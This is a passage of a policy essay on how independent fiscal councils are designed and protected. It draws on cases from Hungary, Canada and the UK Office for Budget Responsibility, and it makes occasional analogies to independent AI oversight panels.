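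Stronger legal protection may shift political pressure onto appointments. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge how political the appointments of central bank governors were. They found that appointments have become more political since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to insulate governors from politicians, and that political appointments were associated with less independence in practice. A likely reason for the increase is that a government that can no longer instruct or dismiss a governor gains more from choosing a friendly one. The effect would probably be weaker for an AI panel, because its members only give advice, while governors set interest rates. Even so, protected tenure is likely to make appointments to the panel more contested.

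### How the OECD scores independence

The OECD has turned its principles into an index of independence. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues updated the index with survey data from 2020, and their version groups the questions into four pillars.

| Pillar | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Appointment on merit; a defined term; a role for different branches of government in appointments; pay |
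| Law and finance | The level of law that created the body; a separate budget; multi-year funding; control over recruitment |
| Operations | Whether the body makes policy recommendations; control of its work programme; full-time leaders; its own website |
| Information and transparency | Share of documents published; public reports; published methods; legal means of getting information |

A pillar's score is the simple average of its answers, and the index is the simple average of the four pillars. Each pillar has four questions, so every question counts for one sixteenth of the total. Having a website therefore adds as much to the index as having multi-year funding. The OECD's principles cover dismissal, but none of the leadership questions does, so a council whose head the government could remove at will might still get full marks for leadership.

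The question about merit may not distinguish councils much either. *Independent Fiscal Councils*, the Joint Vienna Institute's account of a talk held there, reports that all heads of such bodies in OECD countries were appointed on merit and competence. Even when appointments are based on merit, a minister can usually find a well-qualified candidate who is also an ally.

The four bodies that produce official forecasts scored highest on average. These are Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau, the Dutch Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility and the Scottish Fiscal Commission. But scores varied widely among bodies of similar size and function, and some small councils did well. Ireland's council had only six staff but scored highly on finance because the law sets its budget and the money comes straight from the state's central fund. A small AI panel could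 probably have its funding protected in the same way, provided a legislature creates the panel.

Small councils have full-time leaders less often. Of the 38 bodies for which Caldera Sánchez and colleagues list working hours, 17 had only full-time leaders, 14 had only part-time leaders and seven had both. Most of the 17 were offices under a single head. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues say that full-time leadership fosters operational independence, but this is partly true by definition, because full-time leadership is one of the four things their operational score measures. Chile's experience is more persuasive evidence for full-time leadership. Its council's five part-time members must approve everything the technical staff produce, which causes bottlenecks, and the council has lacked the capacity to examine some important fiscal issues.

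### When independence comes under strain

Fiscal councils' average independence scores are highest for the stage at which a legislature writes the founding law and tend to fall for later stages. This makes sense because a council benefits from a good founding law with little effort of its own, but later it must get its findings into the press, deal with parliament and defend its position in disputes. During disputes between a council and a government or its parliamentary majority, politicians have restricted the council's access to information, tried to control its work programme, or cut or threatened its budget, as in Canada and Sweden.

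A fiscal council is also vulnerable when its leadership changes, because the government can appoint a political ally or delay and leave the council without a leader. According to Caldera Sánchez and colleagues, requiring a qualified majority in parliament has helped prevent both in Slovakia and Portugal. This rule makes it hard to appoint a partisan, but it also gives the opposition a veto, and a deadlock can leave the post empty. A founding law can reduce this risk by requiring the search to start early and letting the outgoing leader stay until a successor arrives.

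South Korea's National Assembly Budget Office shows why appointment and removal need separate rules. The Speaker of the National Assembly chooses the office's chief, who has no fixed term, and can dismiss them. To limit the Speaker's influence, the Assembly set up a committee to approve the appointment, which gives both the ruling party and the opposition a say. This helps at appointment but does much less to protect a chief who later publishes something the Speaker dislikes. Legislators were discussing a fixed term when Caldera Sánchez and colleagues wrote.

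Disputes over access to information can arise at any time. Spain's council, AIReF, had a strong founding law, but public bodies refused some of its requests and answered others late, so it missed legal deadlines for publishing its reports. In 2016 it took the central government to court. The government then changed some of the rules. It removed an exception that had sent every request through an intermediary and allowed refusals when the information was "auxiliary". AIReF still wanted a written agreement with the ministries, because the law didn't set out procedures and deadlines in enough detail.

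OECD councils' formal rules on access to information and transparency differ little, but new and old councils alike have recurring problems with access. *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, Casey's OECD slides from February 2026, lists access as a key challenge alongside stable and adequate resources. The Spanish dispute suggests that a right of access should come with deadlines, a narrow list of exceptions and someone to appeal to. AIReF could sue because it had a legal right to information, whereas an AI panel relying on a developer's voluntary promise could only complain.

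AIReF's funding shows how a gap in one rule can weaken another. Most of its money comes from fees that public bodies pay, which protects it from annual budget cuts, but the finance ministry must approve any additional posts. The council has made up for the missing posts with consultants and staff seconded from national institutions. This gets the work done, but seconded staff have ties to their home institutions.

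### Minimum standards in the European Union

The European Union has written requirements for fiscal councils into law. A 2011 directive compelled Spain to set up its council, and an amended directive on national budget frameworks, adopted on 29 April 2024, strengthened the role of councils across the Union. Grevesmühl explains in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* that the amended directive contains provisions on councils' independence, gives them compulsory tasks and applies the principle of "comply or explain" to their assessments, which means a government must either follow the council's assessment or explain why it hasn't.

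The councils themselves had already said what they needed. In 2022 their European network listed these minimum standards, as Caldera Sánchez and colleagues report:

- A mandate to address both government and parliament, and to publish reports and recommendations.
- Sufficient resources, with flexibility in managing them.
- Good and timely access to information.
- Effective use of comply or explain.
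- Sufficient safeguards against political pressure.

The network's list sets goals and leaves most of the detail open. Two countries could both claim sufficient safeguards even if one has eight-year terms and parliamentary appointments and the other has neither. Common standards still help a council in a dispute at home, because it can appeal to a commitment that its own government can't easily rewrite. An international agreement could give national AI panels similar support.

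A comply-or-explain rule makes advice more awkward to ignore without giving the adviser a veto. But the explanation can be thin, and *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* warns that councils may have little effect on a budget if their role in it is limited to comply-or-explain or formal consultation.

### Do fiscal councils work?

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used the 2016 edition of the IMF dataset to study councils that prepare or assess forecasts and councils that monitor fiscal rules. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues summarise the study as finding that, in a broad set of EU countries, independent councils were associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and better compliance with fiscal rules. Beetsma and colleagues called their evidence tentative. Many councils were new, and they differed so much that their average effect was hard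 to estimate.

Later research is mostly consistent with these findings. Studies by Căpraru, Georgescu and Sprincean linked councils to smaller deficits in the EU. They also linked councils that monitor fiscal rules and keep the budget process open to a lower likelihood of government default. In 2023, Beetsma and others found better budget results where highly influential councils produced or evaluated the economic forecasts. Metz and colleagues found that forecasts improved after countries set up councils.

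Debrun and Kinda found in 2014 that fiscal councils were associated with better fiscal results only when they were well designed. The features that mattered were independence in their work, visibility in public debate, a mandate to monitor numerical rules, and a role in producing or assessing forecasts. This supports careful design, but the study treats independence as one feature among several, so it doesn't show how much an eight-year term would achieve compared with a four-year one.

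A more basic problem with all such comparisons is that countries that already favour prudence may be the ones that create strong councils. Suppose, for illustration, that without a council, budget forecasts are too optimistic by 0.2 percent of GDP in ten prudent countries and by 1 percent in ten lax ones. A council reduces the error by 0.1 percentage points in any country that has one. Eight of the prudent countries have a council, but only two of the lax ones do. The average error is then 0.26 percent in countries with a council and 0.84 percent in those without. In a simple comparison, councils would appear to reduce the error by 0.58 points, nearly six times their real effect.

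The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* scores councils on their tasks, independence and communication, and separately scores the strength of each country's fiscal rules. The correlation between the two scores is 0.55, and 0.62 in emerging and developing economies. Countries with strong councils therefore tend to have strong rules as well, which makes it hard to know which of the two led to a good budget. Part of the correlation, though, arises because the score for fiscal rules includes points for having an independent body to monitor them.

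Compliance figures are inconclusive. Councils in advanced economies score higher on average, and before the pandemic about 20 percent of these economies broke their deficit limits, compared with 40 percent of emerging economies. But about 60 percent broke their debt rules, compared with roughly 40 percent of emerging economies. Low interest rates had made borrowing cheap for advanced economies, and councils that could only issue warnings evidently did not prevent the breaches.

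The EU offers a fairer test than most places because its law obliged some governments to create councils they might not have chosen. This reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, since each government still decided how strong its council would be. Spain, for instance, chose a broad mandate and a fairly large staff. Comparing a country with its own past also helps, but many councils were created in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments were also changing their budget rules. Forecasts would probably have improved somewhat as the crisis passed, even without a council.

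Fiscal councils probably make official forecasts more honest, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence for any particular membership rule is even weaker. The same selection problem will arise for AI. If companies with independent safety boards have fewer accidents, it may be because cautious companies are more willing to set up such boards.

### Finding independent experts in a small country

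A small country may have only a few dozen people who understand its public finances well, many of whom have worked for the finance ministry or hope to. Its fiscal council is often tiny too. In 2020, Luxembourg's had seven members, two staff and a budget of about $98,000, while Iceland's had six members and no staff. Countries have tried several ways of finding people who are competent and reasonably free of ties.

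Portugal has put foreign experts on the board of its Public Finance Council. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues consider this a good way to strengthen a reputation for non-partisanship, especially in small countries, and the OECD adds that it reduces the risk of groupthink. A foreign economist is less likely to want a job from the Portuguese government or to have friends in it. Foreigners may know little about how the country's budget works in practice, however, so they fit best on a board with members who do. Foreign experts would also suit AI panels in most countries, since the models are much the same everywhere, but the international pool of AI evaluators is small and has close ties to the developers.

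Members of Chile's fiscal council work part-time and can keep academic or professional jobs. This attracts people who wouldn't give up a university post for a five-year term, and it gives them an income that doesn't depend on the government. The council pays them per meeting, for at most six meetings a month. However, members' lack of time has delayed the council's reports, and it still depends on finance ministry staff for some administrative work. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues suggest that at least one full-time member would help. Part-time members also bring in their other employers' interests, so the OECD asks for strict conflict-of-interest rules when councils use them.

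In Austria, the chambers of business and labour together fill as many voting seats on the Fiscal Advisory Council as the federal government does. This arrangement is meant to balance members' ties rather than prevent them, so that no single interest controls the council. The law forbids members to take instructions from anyone, including the organisations that nominated them. That rule is hard to enforce when members hope for another term, because an organisation that can nominate someone else next time doesn't need to give instructions.

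## Hungary and Canada: pressure on fiscal councils through budgets, vacancies and new laws

In 2010 Hungary's parliament dismantled a fiscal council whose members had nine-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Canada's fiscal watchdog started with much weaker protection and still operates, but it published no new reports for seven weeks in 2026 because its top post was vacant. Neither government had to show misconduct by anyone at these bodies.

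### Hungary's first Fiscal Council

Hungary's budget deficit peaked at nearly 10 percent of GDP in 2006, and in 2008 the country needed emergency loans from the IMF and the EU. As part of the loan programme, parliament passed a law that November creating the Fiscal Council. The economist György Kopits, its first chair, describes its rules in *Independent Fiscal Institutions: Developing Good Practices* (2011).

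The president of the republic, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one of the council's three members. Parliament elected them by simple majority for a single nine-year term, longer than two parliamentary terms. Candidates could not be active party members or have held a political post in the previous four years. Public bodies had two weeks to hand over any data the council requested, including confidential data. Two of the first members, elected in February 2009, immediately gave up their seats on the central bank's monetary council to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*.

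These rules had two weaknesses. Parliament set the council's budget every year, and a simple majority could change the law. The main opposition party, Fidesz, had not supported the law, although its members joined the unanimous vote to elect the council.

### How parliament dismantled it

The council criticised both the Socialist government that had set it up and the Fidesz government that followed. When the Socialists tried to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies, the council objected and the government dropped the idea. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in spring 2010, revived the proposal and passed it despite the council.

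The new government then submitted its 2011 budget. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported on 8 November that the council had complained that the draft did not show how the government derived its main figures from its economic assumptions. For example, spending on public sector wages did not fall as those assumptions implied it would. The council still expected the deficit to shrink, but it found the government's projections for later years grossly optimistic because they overestimated how much a new flat income tax would boost the economy.

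A Fidesz member of parliament responded by proposing to cut the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives the cut as from 835 million forints to 10 million. The government then introduced a bill to disband the council's office, change its membership and narrow its tasks. More than 700 academics and public figures signed a petition against the bill, and the heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch fiscal institutions wrote a joint letter of protest. Parliament still passed the bill in December.

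Kopits calls this a dismissal without cause, but AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns* reports that he resigned as chair from 8 February, citing an "evident cessation of trust" in him. He had served about two years of his nine-year term.

The government's official reason was to save money. The economy ministry also attacked the council's competence in the Hungarian government's *Minefield*, dated 4 January 2011. In September 2009 the council had seen nothing in the government's plans that endangered the 2010 deficit target of 3.8 percent of GDP, and by March it expected to miss the target by only 0.4 percentage points. Fidesz and a group of 29 economists had meanwhile warned of a deficit of 7 or 8 percent. The ministry said only emergency taxes and spending cuts had kept the deficit on target.

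If the ministry was right, the council had made a serious forecasting error. But the forecasts the ministry quoted from the IMF, the central bank and the European Commission were about as optimistic. The error might have justified an outside review of the council's methods, but it was a poor reason to eliminate the staff who made the forecasts.

Protected tenure probably helped while the law was in force. Kopits reports that neither the government nor parliament tried to influence the council's work until its last few weeks. But the rule protected members only from individual removal, so a parliamentary majority could still abolish their jobs. Fidesz also wanted to remove the governor of the central bank, but failed because the European Central Bank objected that this would breach the Maastricht Treaty, which Hungary's parliament could not rewrite.

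### A successor with more power and less independence

The new council also had three members. The president of the republic appointed the chair, who served six years, part-time and without pay. The governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office took the other two seats automatically. Fidesz had just put its own members of parliament into the presidency and the audit office, so at first the governor was the only member who did not owe his seat to the new majority. Kopits also questioned the first chair's impartiality, because the chair was close to Fidesz and ran an insurance company.

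Automatic seats are rarely empty for long, but they make a council depend on appointments to other bodies and on those bodies' work. The new Fiscal Council began without staff. For an opinion on the first half of 2013, it drew on analyses by the audit office and the central bank, whose heads held two of its three seats, and on papers from outside experts and a secretariat.

Yet this council gained a power that the first one had lacked. Before the 2008 law, some people had wanted the council to be able to reject an unrealistic budget, which parliament could then pass only with a two-thirds majority. Others thought this undemocratic or unnecessary, and they prevailed. Hungary's new constitution later required the council to check budgets against a debt rule, and the council could refuse its consent to any that failed. Its chair, Gábor Horváth, has explained that this "veto" covers only the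 formal debt rule and that members may not consider economic or tax policy (Tóbiás 2026, *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza*).

A test like this is only as good as the forecasts that go into it. Ignoring exchange rates and some smaller items,

new debt ratio = old debt ratio / (1 + growth) + deficit ratio

where growth includes inflation. Suppose debt is 75 percent of GDP and growth is 6.5 percent. With a forecast deficit of 3.7 percent, the debt ratio falls to 74.1 percent and the budget passes. With a deficit of 7.5 percent, the ratio rises to 77.9 percent and the budget fails. A government can therefore avoid the veto by forecasting a small deficit, unless the council has the staff to produce a credible forecast of its own.

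Those two deficits are Hungary's official targets for 2026, before and after Fidesz lost power that year. Euractiv's *Un « budget de la réalité » pour remettre la Hongrie* (2026) reports that the new government raised the target from 3.7 to 7.5 percent after its audit put the inherited deficit at 8.3 percent. New governments like to make their inheritance look bad, as Fidesz did in *Minefield*, so the audit figure may be too high. But mid-year corrections had become routine. Haász's *Vita az újraszámolt költségvetésről* (2026) reports that Horváth told parliament this was the eighth year since 2015 in which the budget had needed one. The pandemic explains some of these corrections, but the veto evidently did not produce reliable budgets.

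A veto also gives a government more reason to want loyal people on the council, much as legal protection for central bank governors seems to have made their appointments more political. The bill that Tóbiás describes, which the finance minister submitted in July 2026, would remove the veto, leave the council with only the right to give an opinion, and give it its own line within parliament's budget. If parliament also lets the council hire forecasters, the council could lose formal power but become more independent in practice. An AI panel that could block a model's release but had to rely on the developer's own test results would have much the same problem as the council has with its veto.

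### Canada's budget officer before and after 2017

Canada created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006 to help parliament scrutinise the government's finances. Under the original provisions of the *Parliament of Canada Act* (2006), the officer worked within the Library of Parliament and held office "during pleasure". In practice, the prime minister could remove the officer at any time without giving a reason, as von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner (2015) explain in *Principles for independent fiscal institutions and case studies*.

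Kevin Page, the first officer, nevertheless served his full five years. The pressure came through the office's budget and its access to data. Kopits says the government was less than forthcoming with data. The office had no budget line of its own and was funded from the library's budget. The OECD reports that it was also short of staff and had tense relations with the library. Federal officials also complained about the burden of answering the office's requests.

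A 2017 law dealt with most of these problems. The table compares the two sets of rules, using the act and the OECD's 2026 review of the office.

| Rule | 2006 to 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Cabinet, which could choose from three names submitted in confidence | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both Houses |
| Term | Up to five years, renewable | Seven years, renewable up to a total of 14 |
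| Removal | At the cabinet's discretion | For cause, at the request of both Houses |
| Budget | Part of the library's budget | Separate line, which the officer sets in consultation with the two Speakers |
| Data | Frequent difficulties | Stronger right of access, with restrictions on detailed tax data |

The new rules were weakest when an officer's term ended. Under the current *Parliament of Canada Act*, the cabinet can fill a vacancy for up to six months without asking parliament. Its section on appointments does not let an outgoing officer stay until a successor arrives.

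### The vacancy of 2026

Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended on 2 September 2025. The government had known that date since it appointed him, as Lewis (2026) points out in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*. Yet Giroux learned by telephone, only on his last day, that he would not be staying. About 24 hours earlier, the government had asked Jason Jacques, who already worked in the office, to take over for six months.

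Jacques described these events to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates in February 2026 (*OGGO Committee Meeting*, 2026). He said the way the government had chosen him quickly made people suspect partisanship. Members of parliament and their staff asked how well he knew the prime minister and whether he had donated to the governing Liberal Party. In November the committee had voted to have some of its members interview candidates for the permanent post, but the prime minister's office did not consider itself bound by the vote.

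Jacques's term ended at 5 p.m. on 2 March 2026, and no successor was in place. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2026) announced the next day that it would not publish new reports or take new requests, although staff continued existing work. On 9 March the government nominated Annette Ryan, a senior official at the financial intelligence agency. A day later the committee voted to recommend Jacques for the full term instead. The House of Commons approved Ryan in April by 164 votes to 153. The Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois voted against her (Narcity, *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO*, 2026). She took office on 22 April.

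The office had gone 51 days with nobody in charge and 232 days without a permanent head. The timing was bad because departments were due to publish their spending plans in March and a spring budget update was to follow.

The partisan vote does not seem to have made Ryan cautious. Her office published a new economic and fiscal outlook on 20 October 2026. Four days later, little more than a week before the budget, Van Dyk (2026) reported in *Something to worry about* that Ryan was raising concerns about the federal debt. An officer can evidently criticise the government that chose her, though Ryan has most of her term left and the law allows her to seek another.

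### Locking in the money

A funding lock guarantees a body's income for several years, or draws it from a source that the institution the body oversees does not control. Slovakia's central bank, for example, funds the country's fiscal council.

Multi-year funding would have blocked the first attack on the Hungarian council, the proposal to cut its budget, but not the second, because the government was ready to change the law. It would have been more useful in Canada, where the government was putting pressure on the office within the existing rules and showed no sign of wanting to abolish it.

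A fixed budget loses about 18 percent of its value over five years if inflation is 4 percent a year, so the law should adjust it for inflation and provide a way to increase it if the council gets more work. Funding from a central bank makes the council depend on the bank instead of the finance ministry, which is little help if the government is trying to take over the bank as well.

Secure funding may also make a council complacent. Lewis thinks Canada's office shows signs of this, citing errors in its analysis of carbon pricing. The OECD's review was more favourable, but it was the first outside review in almost 20 years. A law could require an outside review before each new funding period, by reviewers the finance ministry does not choose.

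### Staying until a successor arrives

A holdover clause lets members stay in office after their terms end until their successors take over. Under such a clause, Giroux could have stayed after September 2025 and the office would have kept publishing.

The clause also gives a government that dislikes the incumbent a reason to appoint a successor quickly, because delay keeps the incumbent in place. Without the clause, the government can gain from delay by leaving the post empty or filling it for six months with someone it chooses.

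A government that likes the incumbent then has a reason to delay choosing a successor, because it could keep the incumbent for years beyond the term without asking parliament to approve a reappointment. If appointments need a qualified majority, the opposition can also cause deadlock by rejecting every candidate while an incumbent it prefers stays on. Members who stay past their terms lose much of their protection, since they may have to leave as soon as the government and parliament agree on someone else.

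A time limit reduces these problems. The law could let members stay for up to a year, after which another body, such as a cross-party committee, would choose from a shortlist. The OECD recommends cross-party backing for interim appointments in Canada, as well as an end to reappointment. Cross-party backing would have spared Jacques some of the questions about his loyalties, but parties that can't agree on a permanent officer may not agree on an interim one either.

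A more modest fix would be to let a deputy publish reports during a vacancy. In March 2026 the Canadian office still had its staff and data, and lacked only someone with the legal authority to release its work. Parliament would have received the reports, though from a deputy it had not approved. AI panels should have the same rule, because a developer could release a new model during a 51-day gap.

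### Making the founding law hard to repeal

Entrenching a law means making it harder to change than ordinary laws, usually by requiring a special majority. The requirement has to be in the constitution, or somewhere else that an ordinary majority can't change, because otherwise that majority could repeal the requirement and then change the law.

Even that would not have saved Hungary's council, because Fidesz had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. The new government used the same power in 2026. On 13 July parliament passed the 17th amendment by 139 votes to 6, ending the term of the sitting president, Tamás Sulyok, among other things, according to Népszava's *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény 17. módosítását, Sulyok Tamás búcsúzhat a köztársasági elnöki posztjától* (2026). Constitutional protection would hardly have made a budget adviser's term more secure than the president's.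 Special majorities give more protection in countries where no single party is likely to win one.

Supermajority requirements also make bad rules hard to change. The 2017 law that strengthened Canada's budget officer might have failed if it had needed two-thirds of the votes, and the officer might still be serving at the prime minister's pleasure. It therefore seems wise to entrench only a few basic protections, such as the grounds for removal and a minimum budget, and to leave the rest to ordinary law.

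Kopits thinks that probably only minimum standards set by the EU could have stopped the Hungarian government. This is in tension with his advice that a fiscal council should be home-grown and not the result of outside pressure. Hungary's council came out of a loan programme, and Fidesz, which later dismantled it, had voted for its members but not supported its founding law. Outside commitments, like those the EU has since adopted, are more likely to help a council that already has some cross-party support at home.

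Another option is to let an ordinary majority change the rules for future members only. Sitting members would finish their terms with their existing staff and budget, so a government angry about one report would gain little by rewriting the law. Under this rule, Kopits would have stayed until 2018. But a country with a poor council would have to keep it for just as long, and this rule, too, would have to be protected from change by an ordinary majority.

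## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility: an independent body that relies on government data and staff

The UK's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), lost its chair in December 2025 and waited more than seven months for parliament to approve another, but it still published its spring forecast on schedule. Canada's budget office, by contrast, published no new reports while its top post was vacant in spring 2026. The OBR is one of the few fiscal councils that write the official forecasts behind the government's Budget. Civil servants in the departments whose finances it judges do much of the work.

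### Appointment, removal and money

Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, a three-member Budget Responsibility Committee makes the forecasts. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, appoints the chair and the two other members, each with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. Members serve five-year terms, up to a maximum of two. To stagger the terms, the Act allowed the first two members other than the chair to serve less than five years.

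Requiring MPs' consent makes it harder for a Chancellor to appoint an obvious ally, provided the MPs are willing to refuse. But MPs can't nominate candidates themselves, and a member who wants a second term still needs the Chancellor to nominate them.

The Chancellor can dismiss a member for long absence, bankruptcy, misconduct, breach of the terms of appointment, or being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. These grounds don't include producing an unwelcome forecast, but the last two are broad, and the Chancellor writes most of the terms of appointment. The better protection is that the Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss any of the three forecasters.

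The OBR also has at least two non-executive members, whom it nominates and the Chancellor appoints. They report each year on whether the office has worked with full discretion and impartiality, and they commission an outside review of its reports at least every five years. Under a framework document from HM Treasury (2019), they normally serve three-year terms, renewable once. The Chancellor can dismiss them without MPs' consent, so the people who would report interference have weaker protection than the forecasters.

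The Act leaves funding to the Treasury, which may pay whatever it "considers appropriate". In practice the Treasury sets the budget several years ahead and shows it as a separate line in its spending estimates. Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's spending had risen from £1.7 million in 2011 to £6.4 million, and that the OBR knew its budget until 2028-29 (*Oral evidence*, 16 June 2026). Its first two long-serving chairs, Robert Chote and Richard Hughes, told the committee that they had had enough money (*Oral evidence*, 25 February 2026). But Hughes confirmed that MPs could only protest if a hostile government slashed the budget.

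The same Act protects the national auditor more firmly than the OBR. The Comptroller and Auditor General serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them. A commission of MPs, not the Treasury, reviews the audit office's budget. For two years after leaving the post, the auditor can't work for the government or any body the office audits. The Act sets no such cooling-off period for the OBR, although a Chancellor could write one into a member's terms. Less than three months after resigning, Hughes told MPs that he was a senior economic adviser at Taula Capital, an investment firm.

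### How the office makes a forecast

The OBR has a right of access to any information held by ministers and departments that it may reasonably need, unless another law prevents disclosure. It can also require officials to give "any assistance or explanation" it reasonably thinks necessary. Without this second right, it might receive large amounts of tax data with nobody to explain them.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes how the office prepared its forecast for the Budget of 28 October 2026. Together with the framework document, it gives roughly this sequence:

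1. On 20 July the OBR gave the incoming Chancellor a first assessment of the economy and public finances. The government announced the Budget date on 31 July, since it must give at least ten weeks' notice.
2. Over the summer the OBR forecast wages, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other economic figures, leaving out any new Budget policies.
3. It sent these figures to departments, whose analysts used them to forecast each tax and type of spending. OBR staff questioned the analysts about their methods and about recent data.
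4. The OBR scrutinised the government's estimates of what each new policy would cost or raise, and considered how the policies would affect the economy.
5. The three committee members settled the final judgements and took full responsibility for them.

Chote told the Treasury Committee that in his time the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff in the tax authority, the benefits department and elsewhere supplied material for the forecast. The OBR now has only about 54 people. The OBR and the Treasury also share models of the economy, which they govern and develop jointly under HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

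| Part of the forecast | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Methods, judgements and the content of reports | OBR |
| Models of the economy | OBR and Treasury jointly |
| Data and first estimates for each tax and benefit | Departments, though the OBR can overrule the estimates |
| Policies that the forecast assumes | Government |
| Fiscal rules against which the OBR judges the government | Treasury, with the approval of the House of Commons |
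| Date of the Budget | Government |

The Act forbids the OBR from considering what any alternative policy would do. It can report that the government is likely to miss its borrowing target, but not that the government would meet it with a different tax. The Chancellor can reject the forecast, though Bell says every government has accepted it as the basis for its decisions.

In 2022 the government announced tax cuts worth more than 1 percent of GDP without an OBR forecast. A 2024 law requires the Treasury to request a forecast before it announces any large measure, except a temporary response to an emergency. If the Treasury fails to ask, the OBR must alert MPs and publish its own costing. But a government with a majority can also pass laws that narrow the OBR's duties. The Finance Act 2026 cut the OBR's formal assessments of the government's main fiscal target from one with every forecast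 to one a year.

### Accuracy and the problem of later years

Hughes commissioned a comparison of the OBR's record since 2010 with the Treasury's earlier forecasts. He told the Treasury Committee that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased over the first three years of a forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. This was the OBR's own assessment, and it compared different conditions, since the Treasury's period included the calm years before 2008 while the OBR's included a pandemic and an energy crisis.

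The OBR repeatedly expected productivity to recover faster than it did, which made its revenue forecasts too high. It also relied on governments' plans for departmental spending, which ministers tend to set low for distant years and raise later. Hughes said these increases accounted for all of the recent error in borrowing forecasts for years four and five, because the other errors offset one another.

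Small differences between planned and actual spending growth accumulate. Suppose departments spend £500 billion a year and the government plans to increase this by 1 percent a year, but spending actually grows by 3 percent. A forecast based on the government's plans would be £10 billion too low after one year and £54 billion too low after five.

Chote and Hughes disagree about what the OBR should do with doubtful government plans. Chote considers the error that results from taking such plans at face value "a feature and not a bug", because parliament asked for a forecast of current policy rather than a guess about what future ministers will do. Hughes welcomed a recent change that lets the OBR substitute a more realistic spending figure. An AI panel would face the same choice if a developer promised safeguards it had not yet built. Assessing the model as if the safeguards existed would keep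 the panel out of arguments about the company's sincerity, but readers might mistake the result for a prediction.

According to Chote, the Treasury's worst bias before 2010 was in obscure judgements about particular revenues, such as corporation tax from banks, more than in its view of the economy. The OBR made it harder to hide optimism in those judgements. Chote wanted the Treasury to know that the office would write three pages about any part of the public finances, however boring.

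Outside assessments are mostly favourable. In *The OBR*, a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) note that the office scores 3.08 out of 4 on an OECD index of how well councils can promote sound public finances, against an average of 1.79. They also estimate that fiscal rules and an independent council to monitor them save the UK £37 billion to £55 billion a year in borrowing costs. That estimate applies averages from international studies to British debt, so it has the same selection problem as most research on fiscal councils. The Treasury reviewed the OBR in 2015 and then gave it extra money to carry out the recommendations, which helped, but it meant the OBR was being judged by the department it oversees.

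### The spending forecast of March 2024

The right of access did not prevent a serious failure in spring 2024. The OBR's March forecast relied on Treasury information about departments' budgets, and Bell told the Treasury Committee that there had been "very significant problems" with this information. His party had been in opposition that March and had reason to stress its predecessors' failings. But the OBR had also thought the matter serious enough to investigate whether the Treasury was adequately informing it about the risks to departmental spending.

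The government accepted all the recommendations of the OBR's review. The Treasury must now tell the office every quarter about pressures on departments' budgets. The OBR therefore gets this information without having to know what to ask for, which is a problem for outside directors in the friendly-board model. An AI panel could similarly require a quarterly list of every safety test a developer had started, including those it abandoned.

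### Should an overseer borrow staff?

The argument for borrowing departmental analysts is that they know things a small office could not easily learn. Chote's examples are North Sea oil production and capital gains tax, where the people who maintain the tax system can interpret the latest data. He also thinks the OBR can get information more easily because it writes the official forecast. The UK Treasury needs that forecast to prepare a Budget, whereas a council that only checks a finance ministry's forecast has to extract information from officials who can manage without the council.

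The events of 2024 weaken this second point. The Treasury needs a forecast but may benefit from a flattering one, so its incentives to be open are mixed.

The main objection is that the OBR may take on the government's errors and its way of framing questions. Unlike seconded staff, the analysts stay in their departments and answer to their usual managers. Chote described regular meetings at which the Treasury presented papers on how proposed policies would help the economy. In ten years he never saw a paper about an earlier policy that had turned out worse than expected. Each paper might have been sound, but the selection was one-sided.

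Hughes had a similar experience after 2022. The OBR became more open about how it counted policies' effects on growth, and departments overwhelmed it with proposals. It eventually counted 19 policies as having some effect, but only six remained when it set a minimum effect of 0.1 percent of GDP.

The reply is that the OBR has the last word and can publish its doubts. For example, governments say they will raise fuel duty with inflation but routinely don't. The OBR has to include the increase in its main forecast, but it also publishes an estimate of revenue without it. The OBR also reviews its own errors each year, which gives it another chance to notice when a department's estimates consistently err in the same direction.

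Curtice and colleagues would go further and pay for more analysts inside the OBR. They point out that Belgium's official forecaster has twice as many staff and the Dutch one about three times as many. They also want more than three people on the committee, with some of the new members overseeing only the main assumptions. Bell thinks any body that writes the official forecast has to rely on departments because of the range of information it needs.

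Borrowing staff is safer for the OBR than it would be for an AI panel, because the next year's tax receipts will probably reveal a skewed estimate. A panel that borrowed a developer's engineers would need to repeat some of their tests itself.

### The early release and the chair's resignation

Before the November 2025 Budget, anonymous briefings fed weeks of speculation about the OBR's unpublished forecast. Hughes drafted a letter to the Treasury Committee to correct false reports, including one that the forecast had improved at the last minute.

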